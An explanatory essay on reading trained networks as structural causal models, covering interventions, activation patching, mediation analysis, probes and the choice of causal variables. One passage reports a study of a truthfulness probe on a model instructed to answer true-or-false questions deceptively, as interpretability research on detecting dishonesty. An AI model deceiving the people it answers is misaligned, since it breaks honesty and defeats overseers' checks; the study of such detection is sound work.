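# What is gained and lost by treating a trained network as a structural causal model

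## Structural causal models and how a network is written as one

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another. It consists of variables, equations that compute some variables from others, and a rule for working out the effects of changing one part by hand. The approach goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright's statistical work in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists and philosophers later contributed to it, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it much of its present form.

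Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now use SCMs too. A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while a computer evaluates the function on each new input. The function already consists of equations, but writing it as an SCM also requires someone to choose which quantities count as variables, which of those come from outside, and what it means to change one of them and leave the rest alone.

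### Variables, equations and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill. Four facts about the grill come from outside the model: whether the gas is connected (0 or 1), where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether anyone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
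- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The four outside facts are exogenous variables, meaning that the model takes their values as given. Gas level, flame and cooked meat are endogenous variables, meaning that each has its own equation in the model that determines its value. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, the exogenous values determine all the endogenous ones. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is turned to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is put on, then the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

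Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction. The flame's equation gives its value from its causes, and it can't be rearranged to compute the gas level from the flame. The direction matters when someone intervenes on a variable, which means replacing its equation, usually with a fixed value, and leaving the other equations alone. An intervention can change the variable's effects but not its causes. If someone sets the flame to 1 regardless of gas and igniter (the encyclopedia suggests using kerosene and a match), the meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3.

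All this assumes that we can replace one equation without changing the others. This assumption is called modularity, and Pearl expresses it by calling each equation an autonomous mechanism.

*A Theory of Structural Determination* condenses the definition into a triple (U, V, E): a list U of exogenous variables, a list V of endogenous variables, and a list E with one equation for each member of V. Pearl's version often adds a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous values. According to the university course notes *Causal Modeling*, this is because the causes of the exogenous variables are unobserved, so a modeller can often only assign probabilities to their values. Those probabilities and the equations together determine the probabilities for every endogenous variable. Some conditions are left out of the model entirely. The grill model, for example, has no variable for the oxygen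 a flame needs, and the modeller assumes there is enough.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts the questions one can put to such a model into three kinds. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing indicates about another. A falling barometer indicates a coming storm, because low air pressure produces both. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone set a variable. Pearl writes this with a "do" operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The probability of a storm is high given that the dial reads low, but given do(dial reads low) it stays what it was before, because pushing the needle cuts its link to the air pressure.

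Two models can imply the same associations between variables but different effects of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, by James Woodward, gives an algebraic example. Let Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for all omitted factors. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The original equation for Y and this new equation for Z give the same values of X, Y and Z as the original pair, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two systems. However, intervening to change Y changes Z in the original system (if c is not zero) but not in the rewritten one.

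Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. A patient took no pill and did not recover; would the patient have recovered with the pill? Pearl's recipe for an answer has three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to infer the values of the exogenous variables in this case.
2. Replace the equation of the variable that the question supposes to be different.
3. Recompute the rest, keeping the inferred exogenous values.

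A toy example shows what the recipe adds. Suppose U is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and recovery is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. In one model, recovery equals U whether or not the patient takes the pill, so the pill has no effect on anybody. In a second model, recovery equals U without the pill and 1 − U with it, so the pill reverses every patient's outcome. Both models predict the same result in a randomised trial, with half the patients recovering in each arm. If a patient had no pill and stayed ill, both models imply that U was 0. But the first model implies that this patient would still have been ill with the pill, and the second implies that the patient would have recovered. Knowing the effect of every intervention across a population may therefore not be enough to answer a question about one case, which requires the equations themselves. When the evidence is consistent with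 several exogenous values, step 1 gives a probability for each, and the answer is an average weighted by those probabilities.

Step 1 is trivial for a deterministic network whose input is recorded, because the exogenous values are the input. Computing the counterfactual then only requires running the network again on that input with one equation replaced.

### Woodward's conditions

Pearl defines an intervention as an operation on equations. Woodward wanted an account that also covers laboratories and clinics, where a clumsy manipulation can change the outcome through something other than the cause being tested. His view, interventionism, is that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The encyclopedia entry lists four conditions an intervention must meet to be suitable.

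An intervention must take complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not influence Y by any route that bypasses X. Giving a patient a drug violates this condition if the act of giving it has its own placebo effect. Anything that causes the intervention must also not influence Y by a separate route. This rules out an experimenter who sets a barometer needle according to the air pressure, because air pressure also affects storms, and the needle would still correlate with them without causing them. Finally, the intervention must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

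Overwriting a number in a running program easily meets most of these conditions, but the one about the needle takes some care. A researcher who chooses the replacement value based on the network's input, and then compares many runs, repeats the experimenter's mistake, because the input also affects the output through parts of the network that the researcher did not change.

All four conditions use causal words, so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept, and Woodward accepts this. Strandin (2020) argues in *Taking Control* that the circularity is vicious if the theory is read as a definition of causation, but that the theory still gives a sound account of what one may infer from an intervention. This objection is serious in metaphysics but matters little in the study of networks, because the code already fixes which quantities are used to calculate which others, and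 researchers need an account of sound inference.

### The forward pass as a list of equations

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer's calculation from text to output is called the forward pass. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes it as a set of parallel streams, one for each position in the text.

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the stream at that position. A stack of layers then updates every stream, and each layer does this in two stages. In the first stage, several attention heads run in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each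 earlier one, then computes the weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. In the second stage, a small feedforward network, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both stages add their results to the stream rather than overwriting it.

After the last layer, a transformation turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the scores into the output probabilities for the next token, which sum to one. Any number or vector the network computes along the way is an activation.

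Leaving out some rescaling steps, which are more equations of the same sort, the whole calculation looks like this:

- starting stream at position t = token vector at t + position vector at t
- head output at t = weighted sum of transformed streams at positions 1 to t
- middle stream at t = incoming stream at t + outputs of all heads at t
- outgoing stream at t = middle stream at t + MLP(middle stream at t)
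- output probabilities = normalised scores from the last stream at the last position

The second, third and fourth lines recur in every layer. Read as an SCM, the list has the tokens as exogenous variables and the quantity on the left of each line as an endogenous variable. The right-hand side is that variable's equation, with the weights as constants. No variable can depend on itself, because the program computes each line only from earlier ones. To intervene, a researcher runs the program up to some line, replaces the result with another value, and lets the program continue. The arithmetic does not determine how fine-grained the variables should be. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers draw the graph of a network's computations with whole attention heads as its nodes, or with individual neurons.

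The list contains no probabilities except as outputs. The network computes next-token probabilities by deterministic arithmetic, and chance enters only later, when a token is chosen. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore leave probability out of their definition of a causal model. In their version, even an input variable has an equation, which sets it to a placeholder constant. Supplying an input overwrites that constant, so giving the network a prompt is already an intervention. They note that other writers call these variables exogenous, which is only a difference in convention.

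Other authors do include a distribution. In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues explicitly treated neural networks as structural causal models (as Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021, note in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*) and gave the input neurons random exogenous causes. Without a distribution, one can still ask what any intervention would do on any given input, but not how often two neurons are active together, since that depends on how often each input occurs. *Causal Abstraction* reintroduces probabilities when it measures how closely one model approximates another, and assigns them to the interventions to be tested.

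### A network small enough to run by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a network of thirteen variables, few enough for a reader to check every step. Its task is a simplified version of one that psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons to test abstract thought. The input is four binary digits in two pairs, and the task is to determine whether "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" have the same truth value. They do for (0,0,1,1), where both are true, and for (1,0,0,1), where both are false, but not for (1,0,1,1), where only the second is true.

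The inputs are X1 to X4, the first hidden layer is H1 to H4, the second hidden layer is K1 to K4, and the output is Y. Each unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum of the layer before it, then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The table gives every equation, with the weights as coefficients, and the variables' values in three runs.

| Variable | Equation | Run on (1,0,1,0) | Run on (0,0,0,0) | Run on (0,0,0,0) with H1, H2 set to 1, 0 |
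|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | max(0, X1 − X2) | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| H2 | max(0, X2 − X1) | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| H3 | max(0, X3 − X4) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | max(0, X4 − X3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K1 | max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K2 | max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 | max(0, H1 + H2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| K4 | max(0, H3 + H4) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
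| Reading of Y | zero means "same" | same | same | not the same |

In the normal run on (1,0,1,0), both pairs are unequal, so H1 and H3 are 1. Their contributions to K1 and K2 cancel, while K3 and K4 are each 1. The total for the output is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0, and an output of 0 means the two relations are the same.

H1 + H2 is the absolute difference p between the members of the first pair, and H3 + H4 is the absolute difference q for the second. The output is max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q), which is 0.01 when exactly one pair is unequal and 0 otherwise. The last two weights must be negative, because with +0.99 in their place the output on (1,0,1,0) would be 1.98, which is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* has a larger network for the same task and writes the coefficient as 1 − ε, where ε is any small positive number. For binary inputs, K1 and K2 would be enough on their own, and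 the output would be 1 where the full network gives 0.01.

The last column of the table shows an interchange intervention, a widely used method in this field that is often called activation patching. We run the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input, the source. Here the base is (0,0,0,0), the source is (1,0,1,0), and the activations are H1 and H2, which are 1 and 0 on the source. Setting them to these values in the base run raises K1 and K3 to 1 and changes the output from 0 to 0.01.

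The network outputs "same" for both the base and the source without patching, but "not the same" in the patched run. X1 and X2 are still both 0 in the patched run, just as the gas level stayed at 3 when somebody lit the kerosene, but the later layers receive the values that an unequal first pair would produce. We would expect this output if H1 and H2 together represent whether the first pair is equal, which is how Geiger and colleagues match the network to a simpler circuit. Any source that begins with 1, 0 would supply the same values for H1 and H2.

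The procedure is the same in a language model but involves more numbers. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts, one that stops just before naming France's capital and one that stops just before naming Germany's. A researcher stores the activations from the France prompt, runs the Germany prompt, and replaces one component's activation with its stored value. If "Paris" becomes more probable as the next token, that component carries information that affects the answer.

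The small network also shows why Woodward needed more than one notion of cause. As Strandin explains, X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. In the run on (0,0,0,0), raising H1 to 1 moves the output by 0.01, so H1 is a total cause. The change is small because the effect of −0.99 through K3 nearly cancels the effect of +1 through K1.

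If the last two weights were exactly −1, the routes would cancel, and the output would stay at 0 for every value H1 can take in normal running. H1 would still matter along each route. For example, with K3 held at 0, raising H1 to 1 would change the output to 1. Woodward calls a variable like H1 a contributing cause, meaning that some intervention on it changes the effect when the variables off the path in question are held fixed.

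H1 is not a direct cause of Y in the thirteen-variable model, because changing H1 while K1 to K4 are held fixed does not change Y. If the model omits the K units from its variables and includes their arithmetic in the equation for Y, H1 becomes a direct cause of Y, even though the network's weights are the same.

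## What full access to the equations makes possible

A doctor who gives a patient a drug can see how the patient fares with it, but not how the same patient would have fared at the same moment without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial works around it by comparing groups, but this gives only an average effect, which can hide a lot, as in the pill example above.

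The problem does not arise for a trained network, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A researcher can run the network on a prompt, run it again on the same prompt with one activation changed, and compare the outputs. The difference is the effect of that change on that prompt, so the researcher doesn't need a control group or an estimate. An average over many prompts is an average of effects computed individually. Sampling error matters only when the researcher draws conclusions about prompts that haven't been run.

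Full access to the equations also removes hidden confounding inside the computation. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Epidemiologists can adjust only for confounders that somebody has measured, but a program can record every variable in a forward pass. When a researcher overwrites an activation with a value chosen independently of the input, nothing earlier in the network influences that activation. The choice of prompts can still introduce confounding. If one prompt mentions a nurse and the other mentions a man, they differ in more than gender, and a researcher can't tell from the weights which difference mattered.

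### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In an example Vig and colleagues take from Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's effect through the aspirin is its indirect effect. To measure it in one patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give as much aspirin as the patient would have taken while on the drug. Nobody can observe that amount in an untreated patient, so studies of people need extra assumptions to estimate the indirect effect. In a network, a researcher can record the mediator's value in a second run and patch it into the first.

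Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measure bias by the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is about 13.1. The study defines three effects, each as a proportional change from the original ratio:

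- **Total effect:** replace "nurse" with "man" and let everything else follow. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- **Direct effect:** replace "nurse" with "man", but hold the mediator at its value for "nurse".
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but set the mediator to its value for "man".

The researchers built 2,873 such prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. They differ this much because the effect is based on a ratio, which can grow very large when it starts close to zero.

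To test attention heads, the team used longer prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced "she" with "he", and compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Patching 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. In the profession prompts, patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching them all.

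The effects of individual components, even when computed exactly, need not add up to their joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every model size. But for neurons in the 117-million-parameter model, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

### Why a probe is not enough

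Much of the earlier work on language models relied on probes, which flourished between 2016 and 2019 according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. This is evidence of association, but the network may never use the information.

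In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

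Intervening on a network's activations shows whether the network uses the information in them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from the activations that feed the word-prediction layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase (always guessing the more common answer would give 59%), yet erasing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing parts of speech lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property lowered BERT's accuracy.

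A probe can also point to the wrong place for information that the network does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They then looked for a direction in the activations that encodes the birth year. A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons, and a researcher can patch it by changing only the activation's component along it. They compared three directions:

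| How the researchers found the direction | Error in reading off the birth year | Error after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Search for the direction that works best under patching | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The last column gives the mean squared distance, in decades, between the model's answer after patching and the birth decade of the person whose activation was patched in. The error without patching is also 13.7, so the direction that best predicted birth year had no useful effect. The other two directions roughly halved the error, but even the better one typically missed by about two and a half decades.

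The failure has a simple cause. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, least squares gives each one the weight

weight = (covariance with birth year) / (variance along the direction).

In directions where the activations hardly vary, dividing by the tiny variance turns a small accidental covariance into a large weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. Testing on new names would have exposed the problem in Llama, because the unpenalised probe did worse than the penalised one. It would not have exposed it in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, where the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate on held-out data but patching along its directions barely moved the output.

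The same gap affects probes meant to detect dishonesty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into simpler features. They then removed features while the model was following instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

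### One vocabulary for many methods

These experiments go by different names, but each replaces the equation for an activation and lets the rest of the network run. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use this to bring patching, ablation, mediation analysis, concept erasure, steering and several other methods under one description. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a constant, which is too restrictive for some of them. Steering, for example, adds a vector to whatever the network has computed. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow any operation that takes the old equation and returns a new one. If h is the activation the network would normally compute, the methods compare as follows:

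| Method | What replaces h |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of h over many inputs |
| Activation patching | the value of h on another input |
| Patching one direction | h, with its component along that direction taken from another input |
| Concept erasure | h, with the directions that reveal the concept removed |
| Steering | h plus a chosen vector |

Writing interventions this way may show that two studies that both report "removing" a component measured different effects, because one compared a normal run with setting the component to zero and the other with setting it to an average. The broader definition also covers changes to a single direction spread over thousands of neurons, which overwriting whole neurons cannot isolate.

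### Do researchers claim more than they have tested?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the method behind each claim. They scored both on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactual. They counted "is decodable from" as an association claim, "mediates" as an intervention claim, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 46.5% were no stronger than the method allowed, 41.1% were one level too strong, and 12.4% were two levels too strong.

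The total of 53.5% with some gap depends on how the coding is done and what counts as a gap. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight. When the researchers reran the same model with a fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%. Across seven language models given identical instructions, it ranged from 34% to 66%. Excluding gaps that rest only on a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers the main figure to 47.0%.

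Agreement between the seven models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.56 for the strength of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. It was only 0.11 for the coders' confidence in their scores, so we can conclude little from the main coder's lower confidence about larger gaps.

A more basic difficulty is that Joshi and colleagues class "encodes" as counterfactual in their coding instructions, but class "X encodes Y" as association in the checklist they offer to other researchers. By the checklist's standard, someone who trains a successful probe and writes "encodes" has not overstated anything. They do say that their audit measures how readers could take the wording and does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable. They also mistakenly cite Elazar and colleagues as finding that erasing parts of speech had minimal effect on BERT,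 when word prediction fell by 32 percentage points.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". As an example, they ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They apply Pearl's three steps and conclude that patching performs only the second, which is replacing the activation. They say the first step requires inferring hidden factors behind this particular run, and the third requires holding those factors fixed.

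But a deterministic forward pass has no hidden factors, so the first step is trivial and the third only takes another run. Suppose the two prompts have the same number of tokens and a researcher replaces the layer-5 stream at every position. The later layers then receive exactly what they would from the Colosseum prompt, so the output must match that prompt's. If the researcher replaces the stream only at the last position, the output is harder to predict, but one run will show it. In their coding instructions, Joshi and colleagues class patching on one specific prompt as counterfactual evidence, which is hard to square with the general thesis.

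The thesis is more convincing when the question is about a concept whose place in the network is uncertain. Suppose we ask what Llama would have answered if it had represented a certain person as born in the 1980s. Patching the least-squares direction would suggest that the answer hardly changes, while patching the penalised direction would suggest that it changes. We can compute the result of each patch exactly, but neither result shows that we patched the right direction.

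### What the equations leave open

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. In medicine, an SCM is a hypothesis about the body that can be wrong, whereas an accurate SCM of a forward pass is the program in another notation. For Llama-2-7B, it would contain about seven billion constants, and reading it would explain no more than reading the code and the weights.

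A useful explanation needs far fewer variables than the equations contain. The equations don't determine which variables to use, so researchers have to choose them, and the choice can affect what they find. In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers when they treated attention heads as mediators, but in the word vectors and the first layer when they used neurons instead. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the choice of mediator may not explain the whole difference.

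## Choosing the variables: neurons, directions or concepts

Researchers have tried at least six kinds of unit as the variables of a trained network. An intervention overwrites something different in each case:

| Unit | What an intervention overwrites |
|---|---|
| Single neuron | one number in a layer |
| Attention head | the vector that the head adds to the stream |
| Whole layer | every number that the layer passes on |
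| Direction | one weighted combination of neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | the amount of one vector from a learned dictionary |
| Human concept | whatever the researcher takes to stand for the concept |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary, using as few of them as possible. No line of the original network's code computes a concept such as "the sentence is about France", so a researcher has to decide which neuron or direction represents it before trying to change it.

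A made-up example shows how the choice affects the results. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts about a sentence, u (it is about France) and v (it is in the past tense), in two neurons:

- h1 = u + v
- h2 = u − v

Both neurons are 1 for a present-tense sentence about France and 0 for a present-tense sentence about something else. If a researcher patches only h1 from the France sentence into the other, the neurons become 1 and 0, which gives u = ½ for France and v = ½ for the past tense. The patch has moved the network halfway towards the past tense, as well as halfway towards France, although both sentences were in the present. Patching along the direction h1 + h2 instead changes u to 1 and leaves v at 0.

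Geiger and colleagues describe the same pattern in a network trained on the task from the thirteen-variable example, which is to judge whether two pairs are either both equal or both unequal. In earlier experiments, Geiger and others searched the network for a simple circuit that compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. They found no match when they treated sets of neurons as the variables, but they found one after rotating the space of a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations with new axes.

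Much research on language models now assumes that directions, or other linear combinations of neurons, are enough to represent causal variables. Some small networks are counterexamples. In recurrent networks trained to repeat strings of symbols, for example, a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the string. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form, although some features need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

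### One task, two circuits

Changing the axes can also change what counts as a simple intervention. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits that do the same task. Both take four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and output an answer, C. Below, same(x, y) is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise.

| First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|
| B1 = same(A1, A2) | D1 = same(A1, A2) |
| B2 = same(A3, A4) | D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)) |
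| C = same(B1, B2) | C = D2 |

The first circuit evaluates each pair and then compares the results. The second computes the answer in one step, as D2, and copies it to C. The two descriptions contain the same information, because a one-to-one translation connects them. The second circuit's variables give the first's by B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2), and the reverse translation is D1 = B1 and D2 = same(B1, B2).

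We change one variable in each circuit, using an input where both pairs are equal. The table gives the result in both sets of variables.

| Run | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B1 to 0, leave B2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D1 to 0, leave D2 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B1 and D1 have the same equation and the same value on every input, but setting B1 to 0 changes the answer and setting D1 to 0 does not. This is because setting B1 while leaving B2 alone keeps the judgement about the second pair, whereas setting D1 while leaving D2 alone keeps the final comparison.

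To get the effect of setting B1 to 0 on every input, someone working with the second circuit has to rewrite two equations. D1 becomes the constant 0, and D2 becomes 1 when A3 and A4 differ and 0 when they are equal. The rewriting also depends on earlier interventions. If someone has already fixed B2 at 1, the new equation for D2 is the constant 0.

### Equivalent descriptions

The philosopher Peter Spirtes had made a similar point about causal models in general. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles that stay where they are unless someone moves them. We can describe them by their positions, P1 and P2, or by two mixtures:

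- C = 2·P1 + P2
- D = P1 + 2·P2

If the positions are 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6, so changing one position changes both mixtures. Changing one mixture also changes both positions, since setting C to 0 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to −8/3 and 16/3.

Mixing variables can make a simple system look complicated, while a change of units, such as from inches to feet, has no such effect. Suppose the two positions vary independently across many such pairs, each with variance 1. Then C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The positions don't cause C and D, because C and D are only another description of them. Spirtes also translates a system in which A affects B and nothing else happens. In the mixed variables, each quantity depends on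 earlier values of the other, so the causal graph has a loop instead of a single arrow.

Looking for a set of variables that vary independently can't identify the right variables in a linear system with normally distributed variables, because infinitely many sets pass the test. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help to choose between the sets. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Goodman asked what is wrong with "grue", since "green" looks just as odd to someone who starts from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen".

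### Is causation relative to a set of variables?

These examples support an argument with three premises:

1. Whether X causes Y depends on what would happen to Y if someone changed X and left certain other variables alone.
2. Which variables there are to leave alone depends on the set that the modeller has chosen.
3. More than one set can describe the same system completely.

It follows that X may cause Y relative to one set and not relative to another, with no further fact about which is right.

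One response is to deny that the sets are equally good. Spirtes considers the idea that the particles' positions are the real variables because each belongs to its own region of space. Changing C while keeping D fixed would require moving both particles in a coordinated way. But this argument doesn't cover variables such as intelligence and personality, or inflation and national income, which are not properties of separate regions.

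The argument from space is weak in a network too, because a program can overwrite two neurons as easily as one. The equations give a better reason to prefer some axes. In a layer that applies ReLU, neurons are a simpler choice because each has its own cut-off at zero. If we rotate the axes, the cut-off for one new variable depends on the others, which complicates the equations. The residual stream of a transformer gives no comparable reason, since components add their outputs to it and take weighted sums of it as inputs. If we leave out the rescaling steps, we can rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match, and the equations keep their form.

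Woodward accepts the conclusion for some causal notions and resists it for others. Direct causation is relative to the choice of variables. In the thirteen-variable network, for example, H1 becomes a direct cause of the output if the model omits the K units. For contributing causes, Woodward proposes that X is a cause of Y outright if it is a contributing cause of Y relative to at least one set of variables.

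In one version of that network, the two routes from H1 to the output cancel, so patching H1 has no effect unless the researcher also holds K3 fixed. Under Woodward's rule, H1 is a cause whether or not someone's model includes the K units. Critics reply that this gives up part of interventionism's appeal, which was that people can use a causal claim to control the effect. A researcher who doesn't know about the K units can't use the claim that H1 is a cause to control the output.

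The two circuits raise a harder problem for Woodward's rule. Suppose an engineer builds the second circuit, in which D1 is a wire leading nowhere, so cutting it would never change the answer. The first circuit's variables also describe this device, and in that set the quantity on the wire is a cause of the answer. Woodward's rule therefore makes a dead-end wire a cause unless it limits which sets of variables are allowed.

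The remaining option is to accept that causal claims are relative to the choice of variables. This causes few problems for networks, because once we have chosen the variables, the program determines the effect of each intervention, so researchers who use the same variables will get the same answer. But a claim that some direction causes an output is incomplete until we know what the researcher held fixed while changing that direction.

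### Changes with no single effect

Sometimes the chosen variables don't settle what it means to change one of them. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain this with cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which helps prevent it. Their figures are hypothetical:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
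|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In Spirtes and Scheines's imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives an overall rate of heart disease of about 0.48. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower the rate to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which component is high. A randomised trial would give one number, which would depend on the diet or drug used, and no one could tell from the data that another way of reaching the same total has a different effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range or answering "can't tell".

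The ambiguity disappears if the outcome depends only on the total. In their second version, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, so setting the total to medium gives 0.3 whatever the mix. But the effect on another disease in their model remains ambiguous, because the probability of that disease is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL.

In the thirteen-variable network, "the first pair is unequal" can be true because H1 is 1 and H2 is 0, or the other way round. The ambiguity is harmless here because the later layers use only the sum of H1 and H2, so both settings have the same effect on the output. If a later unit took input from H1 alone, the effect on that unit would depend on which setting the researcher chose.

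Directions can be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Suppose neurons a and b track two different features of the input, and a researcher studies the direction a + b. Later layers compute a score of 3a − 2b, so a raises it and b lowers it. Both neurons start at 1, and the researcher wants to know the effect of raising the sum from 2 to 4.

| How the sum rises to 4 | a | b | Score (1 at the start) |
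|---|---|---|---|
| Through a alone | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Through b alone | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| By patching along the direction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| By the same patch after rescaling a | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1 |

The usual way to patch a direction is to change the activation along it and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Here this keeps a − b fixed, so each neuron's activation rises by half the increase in the sum, and the score rises by 1. This operation is well defined, but it doesn't settle whether the result should be called the effect of the sum.

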